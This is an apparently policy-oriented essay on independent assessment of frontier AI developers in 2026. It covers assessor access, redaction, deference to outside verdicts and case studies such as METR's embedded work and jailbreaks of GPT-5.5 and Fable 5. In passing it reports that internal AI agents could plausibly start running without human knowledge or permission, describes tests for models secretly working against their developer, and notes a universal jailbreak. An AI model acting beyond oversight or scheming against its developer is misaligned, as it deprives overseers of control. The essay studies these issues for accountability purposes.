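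If assessors come only occasionally, a developer that chooses the dates can invite them when it expects a good result. A fixed timetable prevents this but gives the developer time to tidy up. Surprise visits, which food inspectors use, avoid both problems, but a developer may struggle to vet visitors and find them secure laptops at short notice. Until permanent assessors are practical, a developer could accept a visit every few months and an extra one after any serious incident or large jump in a model's abilities.

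### Independence

Developers choose their assessors and can stop inviting them. METR was unusually frank about the effects of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected its judgement calls. It contested relatively few of the companies' redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered hard to defend and of little relevance to its main conclusions.

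METR stands by those conclusions. Its candour is a reason to trust it, but also shows that an honest assessor may be lenient with a company it depends on.

As simple safeguards, assessors should disclose their conflicts of interest, keep control of their own text and refuse any payment that depends on the result. Other safeguards have drawbacks. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and a similar rule for AI assessors would make it harder to recruit from a small pool of experts. Regularly replacing assessors keeps them from getting too close to the company's staff, but each new team has to learn the company's systems.

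According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says its assessors should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team at Anthropic also keeps its work separate from that of METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects.

Assessors need legal protection too. A developer should promise not to sue them for tests they run in good faith within the agreed limits, and should preserve any right they have to report wrongdoing. Otherwise, cautious assessors may test less and soften their criticism.

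### Redaction and publication

An AI company should be able to remove some things from any detailed report on its safeguards. Suppose an assessor finds that a company's monitoring misses one dangerous action in five, and explains which kind it misses. The company can fairly cut the explanation, because it would help someone avoid the monitoring. It should leave the figure of one in five, which is embarrassing but not much use to an attacker. If it cuts the figure anyway, the assessor should be able to write that the company removed a number that affects the conclusion.

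A good redaction clause lists the protected kinds of information in advance, such as customers' data, and forbids the developer from cutting a finding because it is unfavourable. The assessor's right to disclose that something was cut is just as important, because without it readers cannot tell whether a report is complete or missing its worst findings.

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of publication.

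| What the public gets | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No secrets escape, so more companies may agree to take part | The public cannot use the assessment at all |
| A statement that a review took place | Almost as safe for the company | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
| A summary of the findings | Quicker to prepare and easier to check for secrets | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
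| A detailed report | Readers can follow the reasoning and spot gaps, and other developers can learn from it | More work, more risk of leaks and more arguments over redactions |

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The company would have a short time to correct errors and could publish its disagreements alongside the report. Reports on deployment decisions should also be timed to the model's release, because a report on a model's safeguards is much less useful to critics after the company has replaced the model.

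Some agreements let a company withdraw before the assessor publishes. This may persuade a nervous company to take part, but it distorts what the public learns. Suppose ten companies take part and four get bad reports. If three of those four withdraw, the public reads six good reports and one bad one, and a failure rate of 40% looks like 14%. METR let companies leave the Frontier Risk Report silently until they had approved the use of any of their non-public information. The report names four participants, but readers cannot know whether a fifth withdrew. If a developer insists on a right to withdraw, the assessor should still be able to publish the dates and purpose of the assessment, so that people can see that a report is missing.

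### When a finding is urgent

An assessor who finds a serious problem shouldn't have to wait for the next report. Anthropic acted quickly on some of METR's findings in March, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused.

Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors first send their findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. That person has a clear duty to respond, but may lack the power to delay a profitable launch or prefer to play the problem down. Serious disagreements would go to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the assessor would write to a government agency. Charnock and colleagues expect this last step to be difficult while assessments are voluntary, since a company can avoid it by not inviting assessors.

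They don't specify what should trigger each step. For releases, one workable rule would be to tell the board about any serious finding still unresolved a week before launch. That rule wouldn't settle whether the company should then follow the assessor's recommendation.

### Four arrangements from 2026

Developers tried several versions of these terms in 2026.

| Arrangement | Assessors | Access | Publication | Redactions |
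|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, covering 16 February to 16 March | METR, at four developers | Each developer's most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning, and information about internal use and monitoring | METR needed no approval for the public report, but developers could leave silently | Developers could remove or disguise their non-public information; METR announced only the cuts it thought highly relevant |
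| Pilot at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A 61-page report for OpenAI and a broad summary for the public | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the assessors could not disclose the cuts on their own |
| Anthropic's top tier, announced 15 October | Six METR staff | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Defined categories only; METR can dispute cuts in public |
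| OpenAI's first phase, announced 16 November | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Selected models, data, code and staff, with different terms for each assessor | Varies; Apollo will publish two reports | OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The Frontier Risk Report shows how much an assessor can say without revealing secrets. In it, METR reached a conclusion that no outsider could have reached from system cards alone: AI agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started running on their own without human knowledge or permission, though only on a small scale and without being able to make themselves very hard to stop.

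The public got less from the summer pilot at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the nonprofits METR and Redwood published their summary on 22 October. The summary described OpenAI's monitoring as of 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI had been expanding the system since. Both this pilot and METR's earlier work at Anthropic found weaknesses in how the companies monitored their agents. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

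Anthropic's October terms are the strongest of the four, but they apply in full only to METR. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Assessors in the first tier answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Those in the third also get access like an employee's.

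SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier, so Anthropic can veto its findings but not METR's. Some extra care is reasonable because details about biological weapons can be unusually dangerous to publish. But defined redactions could remove those details without giving Anthropic control over the conclusion. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

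The week of the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Another complaint is that METR's team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners, with decades of established procedure. He expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Six people may not be too few, since a nuclear plant may have only two resident inspectors. But an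 AI company changes much faster than a power plant, so METR should say in its reports which parts of Anthropic it had no time to examine.

### OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". He was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November gave the four assessors substantial access, but less than Altman had promised.

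Apollo got the most detailed public terms. According to the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test whether training encouraged OpenAI's models to work secretly against the company, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to hide data just because it is unfavourable.

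Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If another employee approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The publication rule keeps Apollo from publishing gossip, and the right to report a refusal makes the rule much less harmful than it first appears. But that right doesn't help an engineer who is afraid to talk because OpenAI will hear about the conversation.

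METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. But as Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

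Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The Information had reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not consider it as independent as Apollo's or METR's scrutiny.

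Critics focused on access to staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak has his own dispute with OpenAI, but he had worked with METR's investigators and knows what assessors need.

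OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list and could request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

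Ahmad's point is fair. Unfinished models and their training data are among an AI company's most closely guarded possessions, and few outsiders have seen them. The lack of standards is a weaker defence, because Anthropic had managed without them a month earlier. Clubic reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on similar risks.

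The November terms do not give assessors employee-like access in any ordinary sense, since an employee can talk to colleagues without an approved list. OpenAI could have said so, explained why it was starting with less, and either given a date for the rest or admitted that it had changed its mind. Instead, it said that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord. That is probably true, but the commitments in the Accord are weaker than what Altman had promised, and Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention the promise. He still welcomed the agreements because no one had forced OpenAI to sign them and the assessors were good.

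### What laws and pledges require

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. The Accord is voluntary, so a company could choose a friendly auditor and show it very little without facing a legal penalty. Developers' own safety frameworks are not much firmer. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google as using outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

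The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, requiring the companies that sign it to ensure that qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. An assessor could do this by testing a model remotely, without speaking to the staff.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect, requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with its section on safety frameworks. They must also publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A company can't skip the audit in a bad year, as it could a voluntary assessment. But an auditor could confirm compliance without deciding whether any of the developer's models was safe to release.

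## When to follow an outside assessment

If an assessor with good access concludes that a company should not release a model and the company disagrees, the company can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the developer does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the assessment as evidence | Updates its own view, which may or may not change the decision | The developer |
| Comply or explain | Follows the recommendation, or publishes its reasons for not following it | The developer, in public |
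| Give the assessor a veto | Agrees beforehand not to release the model without the assessor's consent | The assessor |
| Obey an order | Does what the law requires, whether or not it agrees | The government, subject to the courts |

Deference means acting on someone else's judgement even when one's own differs, so a developer can obey an order while still arguing that it is wrong. A developer defers when it grants an outside assessor a veto, but not when it treats an assessment as evidence, because it then still acts on its own updated view. A comply-or-explain policy falls somewhere between, since a developer may follow a recommendation it doubts to avoid defending those doubts in public.

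Developers have promised to do little more with outside assessments than treat them as evidence. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's framework at 25% on having outsiders repeat its evaluations, because OpenAI promised to work with outsiders only if it decided that a release needed deeper testing.

### The developer's stake in the answer

A developer makes money from a release, so it has a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in the model's favour, and even honest staff may do so. For example, if testers fail to break a model's safeguards, the safeguards may work or the testers may have run out of time. A team that has promised a launch date will find the first explanation more attractive.

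*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford Martin School policy paper, lists this conflict of interest as one of the main difficulties with companies assessing their own models. The developers' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), agrees that outsiders can bring "important perspectives that complement internal safety work". This is a reason for developers to consider outside assessments, but it doesn't justify giving outsiders a veto.

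A developer should not be the only judge of its model, because it has a conflict of interest. But an outside assessor is not necessarily a better judge, because assessors have interests too. An assessor that clears a model shortly before a disaster may never recover its reputation, whereas one that blocks a harmless model may hear complaints only from the developer.

### When an equally good judge disagrees

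Another argument for deference applies even to a developer with nothing to gain. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2006) asks how far people should shift their opinions towards those of an adviser who disagrees with them.

He starts with a man who completely trusts his weather forecaster's judgement. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does he. Now suppose she says 5%, but he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should not adopt her 5%, because she lacks an important fact, but he should not ignore her either. He should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga writes this as a formula:

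P(H, given that the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H, given X)

H is the claim, P′ gives the adviser's probabilities, and X is the information that only the listener has. When a developer is listening to an outside assessor, H might be "criminals can get around this model's safeguards" and X might be the company's monitoring records. The developer should ask what the assessor would conclude if she had seen the records, and the most reliable way to find out is to show them to her.

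Complete trust is rarely sensible. If the forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, Elga would decide that she was crazy. He therefore also considers an adviser whose judgement is only as good as one's own. He argues that if two such people reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own. David Christensen, another philosopher, has defended a similar position.

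Elga argues that it is absurd to assume you are probably right whenever an equally reliable judge disagrees with you. A developer's staff and an assessor might each rate 100 transcripts of a model's behaviour and disagree about 20. If the staff could assume that they were probably right each time, they could conclude that they were the better judges, even though they had learned only that the assessor disagreed with them.

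Giving an outside assessment equal weight can change a decision. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a serious flaw at 4% and an equally good assessor puts it at 20%. The midpoint is 12%. If pausing is worthwhile above 10%, as in the earlier example, the developer should pause even though its own estimate is below 10%.

Elga considers two objections to his view. The first is that people might have to give up their convictions on every controversial subject. The second is that someone with 99 equally able colleagues would have to count her own careful thinking as one opinion in a hundred. He believes his view survives both. The second matters little to an AI developer, which is unlikely to find more than two or three competent assessors for a new model.

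The philosopher Thomas Kelly raises a more serious challenge in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). He argues that what people should believe depends on their total evidence, which includes the original evidence and the fact that somebody disagrees about it. If the transcripts support the developer's reading, the developer may be entitled to give that reading extra weight. But staff who had misread the transcripts could feel just as sure. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* calls Kelly's challenge ingenious but maintains that something close to equal weight is correct.

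For developers, the assumption that both sides have the same evidence matters more than this dispute. Kelly describes two people who reach different views "on the basis of our common evidence", but a developer and an assessor seldom have the same evidence. The developer should therefore share what it can before deciding how much weight to give the disagreement. If the assessor sees everything relevant and still objects, the developer can no longer blame the objection on missing context.

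This argument is about what a developer should believe. A developer could accept it and still refuse to give the assessor a veto, since it could take the assessor's view seriously each time and make the decision itself.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia, thinking they could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have brought in rabbits before him.

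*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem. When several people can each take an action that affects everybody, the person who acts is likely to be the one who most overestimates its benefits. This can happen even if they are all well-meaning and unbiased.

Suppose that five developers could each release a model with the same dangerous capability, and that any such release would do more harm than good. Each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore 41%. For N developers who each have a probability p of making the mistake, the formula is:

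P(at least one harmful release) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. A developer could imagine that it is the only one of the five that thinks the release is safe, and ask whether it would still go ahead. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two decision-makers, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 times the typical error in their estimates. With four, each estimate should be at least as large as the typical error.

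An outside assessor is another possible remedy. The table extends the example to assessors who also have a 10% chance of being wrong, whether the release would be harmful or useful. We assume all errors are independent.

| Who must agree to a release | Chance that at least one of five developers makes a harmful release | Chance that assessors wrongly block a useful release |
|---|---|---|
| Only the developer | 41% | 0% |
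| One assessor, shared by all the developers | 4.1% | 10% |
| All of five assessors | Less than 0.001% | 41% |
| Most of five assessors | 0.4% | 0.9% |

If five assessors each have a veto, the unilateralist's curse applies in reverse, because the most pessimistic assessor decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. In the table, a committee of assessors that votes does much better than five assessors with separate vetoes.

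These figures depend on the errors being independent. If all five assessors use the same flawed test, a majority vote may be little better than one opinion. Developers can share mistakes too. If all five developers always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful release without an assessor would be 10%, not 41%.

The unilateralist's curse gives a developer less reason to defer to an outside assessment when the developer can reverse its decision. It applies most strongly to downloadable models, because one company's mistake makes the files permanently available to everyone. But withholding a model may achieve little if a rival has already published an equally capable one.

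*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the case against acting alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a good reason not to require everyone's consent for every new technology. But past mistakes were mostly recoverable, so we can learn little from them about mistakes that nobody can correct.

### What assessors cannot see or test

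Assessors often know less than the company they are assessing. Charnock and colleagues report that most assessors have had no access to developers' live internal systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes future audits that would cover a company's security, product controls and governance as well as its models. An assessor who has examined only the model may misjudge the release as a whole because she hasn't seen how the company monitors for misuse.

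A developer can follow assessors on the questions they examined. A specialist who has tested a model's knowledge of viruses deserves more deference on that subject than on whether to launch next week. The developer also controls much of what an assessor can see, so it cannot fairly withhold its monitoring records and then reject her conclusion because she hasn't seen them.

Even with better access, testing can show that a model's safeguards can be broken but not that they are unbreakable. If an expert fails to break them after 50 hours, an attacker might still succeed after 60. Assessors therefore can't certify that a model is safe, and a company that waited for them to do so would never release anything.

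An assessor can answer a more limited question, such as whether a team of experts could defeat the safeguards within 50 hours. The developer and the assessor, or preferably a regulator, then have to decide what result is good enough, which depends partly on values.

### Who pays the assessors

Assessors may also depend on the companies they judge. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisations that ran them and the people who paid for them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card.

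The same outside evaluators repeatedly appeared on different developers' cards, and developers funded some of the organisations that evaluated their models. The money came mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. The study could trace only the links that evaluators and funders disclosed. The count also doesn't measure how much each evaluation influenced a release, and one month of outside work may matter more than ten routine internal tests.

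A majority view among assessors deserves less weight when most of them have the same funder. If four out of five get their funding from one foundation, they may share its assumptions about which dangers matter, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Developers have influence even over assessors they do not pay. Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that developers choose who gets access to their models and which findings to feature in system cards. He thinks they have used mildly frightening results to their own advantage, which puts evaluators under suspicion of working with them.

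One response, proposed in Tech Policy Press, is for developers to pay into a common fund for assessments. An assessor would then not need to please any particular company to get its next contract, though the money would still come from the industry.

An assessor that depends on a developer for income wants to be invited back, which gives it a motive to approve the developer's model. Its approval therefore deserves some suspicion. If it issues a warning despite that motive, the developer should take the warning more seriously.

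### Who is responsible for the decision

A company that defers to an assessor may try to blame the assessor if something goes wrong. This could make people less safe, since the company's own staff might stop looking for problems once somebody else has to approve the release.

The developer can avoid this by giving the assessor the power to stop a release but not to require one. If the assessor raises no objection, the developer still has to decide whether to go ahead, and it remains responsible for any resulting harm. The assessor's approval should not excuse the developer any more than good test results would.

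An assessor should also be accountable for blocking a useful model. If a hospital has to wait for a tool that would have found a flaw in its software, the hospital deserves to know why. A private assessor chosen by the developer has no public mandate to block a model, so it should publish its reasons. Where the stakes are high enough for a permanent veto, a legislature should decide who holds it.

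### The missing test of GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after testing by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's system card, AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it.

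AISI thought this might mean GPT-5.5 could attack small, poorly defended networks without human help once inside. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that the simulations had no active defenders, so the results may overstate what the model could do against a better-protected target.

OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop the public from using these capabilities for crime. AISI found a universal jailbreak, which bypassed the safeguards across a wide range of requests, including every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. AISI could not check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI gave it was misconfigured.

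The other outside testing OpenAI cited showed that the final safeguards blocked the serious jailbreaks those testers had already found. This was useful evidence about known attacks but weaker evidence about attacks nobody had yet tried, which was the reason for wanting AISI to try again.

Transformer argued that no developer should make such decisions alone. It accepted that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe and that OpenAI's account monitoring offered extra protection.

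AISI had not reached a verdict on the final safeguards, so the dispute was about whether OpenAI should have waited for one. AISI's first jailbreak had taken six hours of expert work, so a repeat test might have added only a few days. OpenAI admitted in the system card that the check was missing, but the passage gives no reason for going ahead without it. Under comply or explain, OpenAI would have had to either wait for the test or publish its reason for not waiting. That demand would have been proportionate, since OpenAI could still restrict the model after release.

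### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in June was about an order, not a recommendation. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

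Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter did not specify the danger. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but officials had given it only verbal evidence.

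Anthropic complied but disagreed publicly. It wrote that the technique found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. In its view, a rule that stopped models over one limited jailbreak would stop nearly every new model from every leading developer. But it supported giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

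Anthropic gave a fuller explanation on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

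If those tests are right, the Amazon report was a poor reason to suspend Fable, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its first statement also did not mention the code for exploiting a flaw. The code did not necessarily make the technique dangerous, but readers needed to know about it to judge Anthropic's claim that the findings were minor.

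Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. If weaker models can do the same things, the restriction inconveniences users without making them much safer.

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government changed its mind about the danger or accepted the new filter as a compromise.

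There was also reason to doubt that the government was impartial. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Donald Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute about military contracts. The Pentagon later called the company a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or an extreme concern for national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by repeatedly describing its own product as dangerous.

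Anthropic was right to obey the order. A company that obeys only the orders it considers well founded leaves the government with no real power to stop a dangerous release. But Anthropic had no reason to adopt the government's opinion, because officials had given it almost no evidence and it had evidence of its own that they might not have seen. It was right to test the claim and publish the results. It should also have asked somebody independent to repeat the tests and publish the results under their own name.

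### The delay of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the Fable order, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its release. It had never made such a request of an American AI company before. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had expected that it might have to release the model gradually, but it had not expected the government to approve individual customers.

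OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default, because it kept good tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. According to TechCentral, Sam Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI had written in its post only that it had shared the participants' names with the government.

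OpenAI gave two reasons for agreeing. The first was that a limited preview offered the best route to a wide release, which was a reason to keep officials happy but didn't suggest that the model needed more testing. The second reason was better. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, did not reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk, but acknowledged that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

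Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the delay as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's suspension. The delay was legally voluntary, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to worry about what would happen if it refused.

OpenAI launched the model publicly less than two weeks later. Axios, as cited by Cyprus Mail, reported that the administration had approved a broad release after more testing and meetings. A delay that short was worth accepting, provided the extra testing could have changed the decision. But the government had cited security concerns without explaining how its reviews would work. Axios reported in June that the administration had until August to set up a classified process for deciding which models needed review. Some of the evidence may need to stay secret, but if the standard is also secret, developers cannot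 tell whether they have met it, and critics cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly.

### When a developer should accept a veto

A developer should defer most to an outside assessment when a mistake would be irreversible, the assessor has good access and sufficient independence, and both sides agreed on a threshold beforehand. None of the three cases met all of these conditions.

| | Could the developer withdraw the model? | What had the assessor seen? | Was the assessor independent? | Was there an agreed threshold? |
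|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and GPT-5.5 | Yes | An early version of the safeguards, but not a working final version | Yes, it is a government body with no stake in sales | No public one |
| The government and Fable 5 | Yes | At least one report of a jailbreak; some officials had also helped test the safeguards before launch | Doubtful, given its quarrel with Anthropic | No |
| The government and GPT-5.6 | Yes | A month of previews and meetings | No evident quarrel with OpenAI, but officials answer to politicians | No, the process was still undefined |

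Being able to withdraw a model gives only partial protection, because a company cannot undo a cyberattack that happens before the withdrawal. Even so, a developer should be most willing to give outside assessors a veto over downloadable models, which it cannot withdraw at all.

The threshold matters because people who disagree about a model will also disagree about how bad a finding is. In June, Anthropic proposed a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale measures how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily people could discover it.

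By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability and breadth. It might score higher on ease, since Anthropic said it essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The companies would still have to decide how to combine the scores and at what total to stop a release. If developers alone set that total, they could choose one that their models would rarely reach, so independent assessors and governments should help set it.

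A developer that plans to publish a downloadable model could make this commitment (the details are invented):

> The assessor will have 15 working days to test the exact model we intend to publish, with its refusals removed. If it completes the agreed network attack in more than one of ten attempts, we will not publish the model. If we supply a faulty version, the 15 days will start again when we replace it. The assessor will publish its result and its reasons, and our chief executive cannot overrule the result.

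The assessor tests the model without its refusals because anyone who downloads the files can try to remove those refusals. The deadline stops the assessor from blocking a release by doing nothing. Restarting the deadline period stops the developer from benefiting from a configuration error like the one that prevented AISI's final check of GPT-5.5.

The developer may also want a second opinion if the assessor blocks the release. Suppose that two assessors each have an independent 10% chance of error, and that the release is blocked only if both object. The chance of wrongly blocking a safe model falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of clearing a dangerous one rises from 10% to 19%. That added risk may be acceptable for a model the company can switch off. For a model released as downloadable files, which nobody can recall, the developer should be able to appeal only on the ground that the assessor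 did not follow the agreed method.

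## Tracking what was done about each finding

A developer can accept an assessor's findings, promise changes and then forget to make them. Outsiders will notice only if somebody lists the findings and records what happened to each one.

### What the Belfer Center counted

In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to build such a list from public documents. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

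| What they counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 18.8% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 84.8% of adverse findings |
| Significant-risk findings with no adequate public response from the company | 154 | 86.0% of significant-risk findings |

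The researchers counted a finding as adverse if it was empirical, concerned a model or developer they could identify, and might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Because companies wrote those frameworks, it is harder for them to dismiss the selection. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk in advance, which made it harder to adjust them to get a striking result.

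A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connected it with the finding. Just 25 of the 179 findings had such a response.

The researchers also looked for effects on public policy and documented some uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%). Only one of those cases involved binding action, so governments did little to make up for the companies' lack of response.

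Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues that recommends embedded assessments, so he had already argued for more outside scrutiny. Even so, the study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify.

### What a company's silence shows

The 86% figure can include problems that companies fixed. Suppose a university team reports a way around a model's filters and the developer blocks it the next morning. The study still counts this as no response if the developer says nothing, or if it announces "improved safeguards" without mentioning the team. Security staff may have a good reason not to disclose a fix.

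If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings without a documented response, 77 of the 179 would remain unfixed, or 43%. If they had fixed nine in ten, only about 9% would. Nobody outside the companies can tell which figure is closer. The number unfixed could also be higher than 154, because some of the 25 documented responses may not have worked.

The list of findings is also incomplete. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that developers largely control what outsiders assess and which results become public. The count would exclude any problems that a developer kept assessors from examining.

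Silence is still some evidence of inaction, since companies usually like to announce improvements. But the study is much stronger evidence of a failure of accountability than of inaction, because a company that has fixed a flaw can usually say so in a sentence without revealing how.

### Replies to crash investigators and drug inspectors

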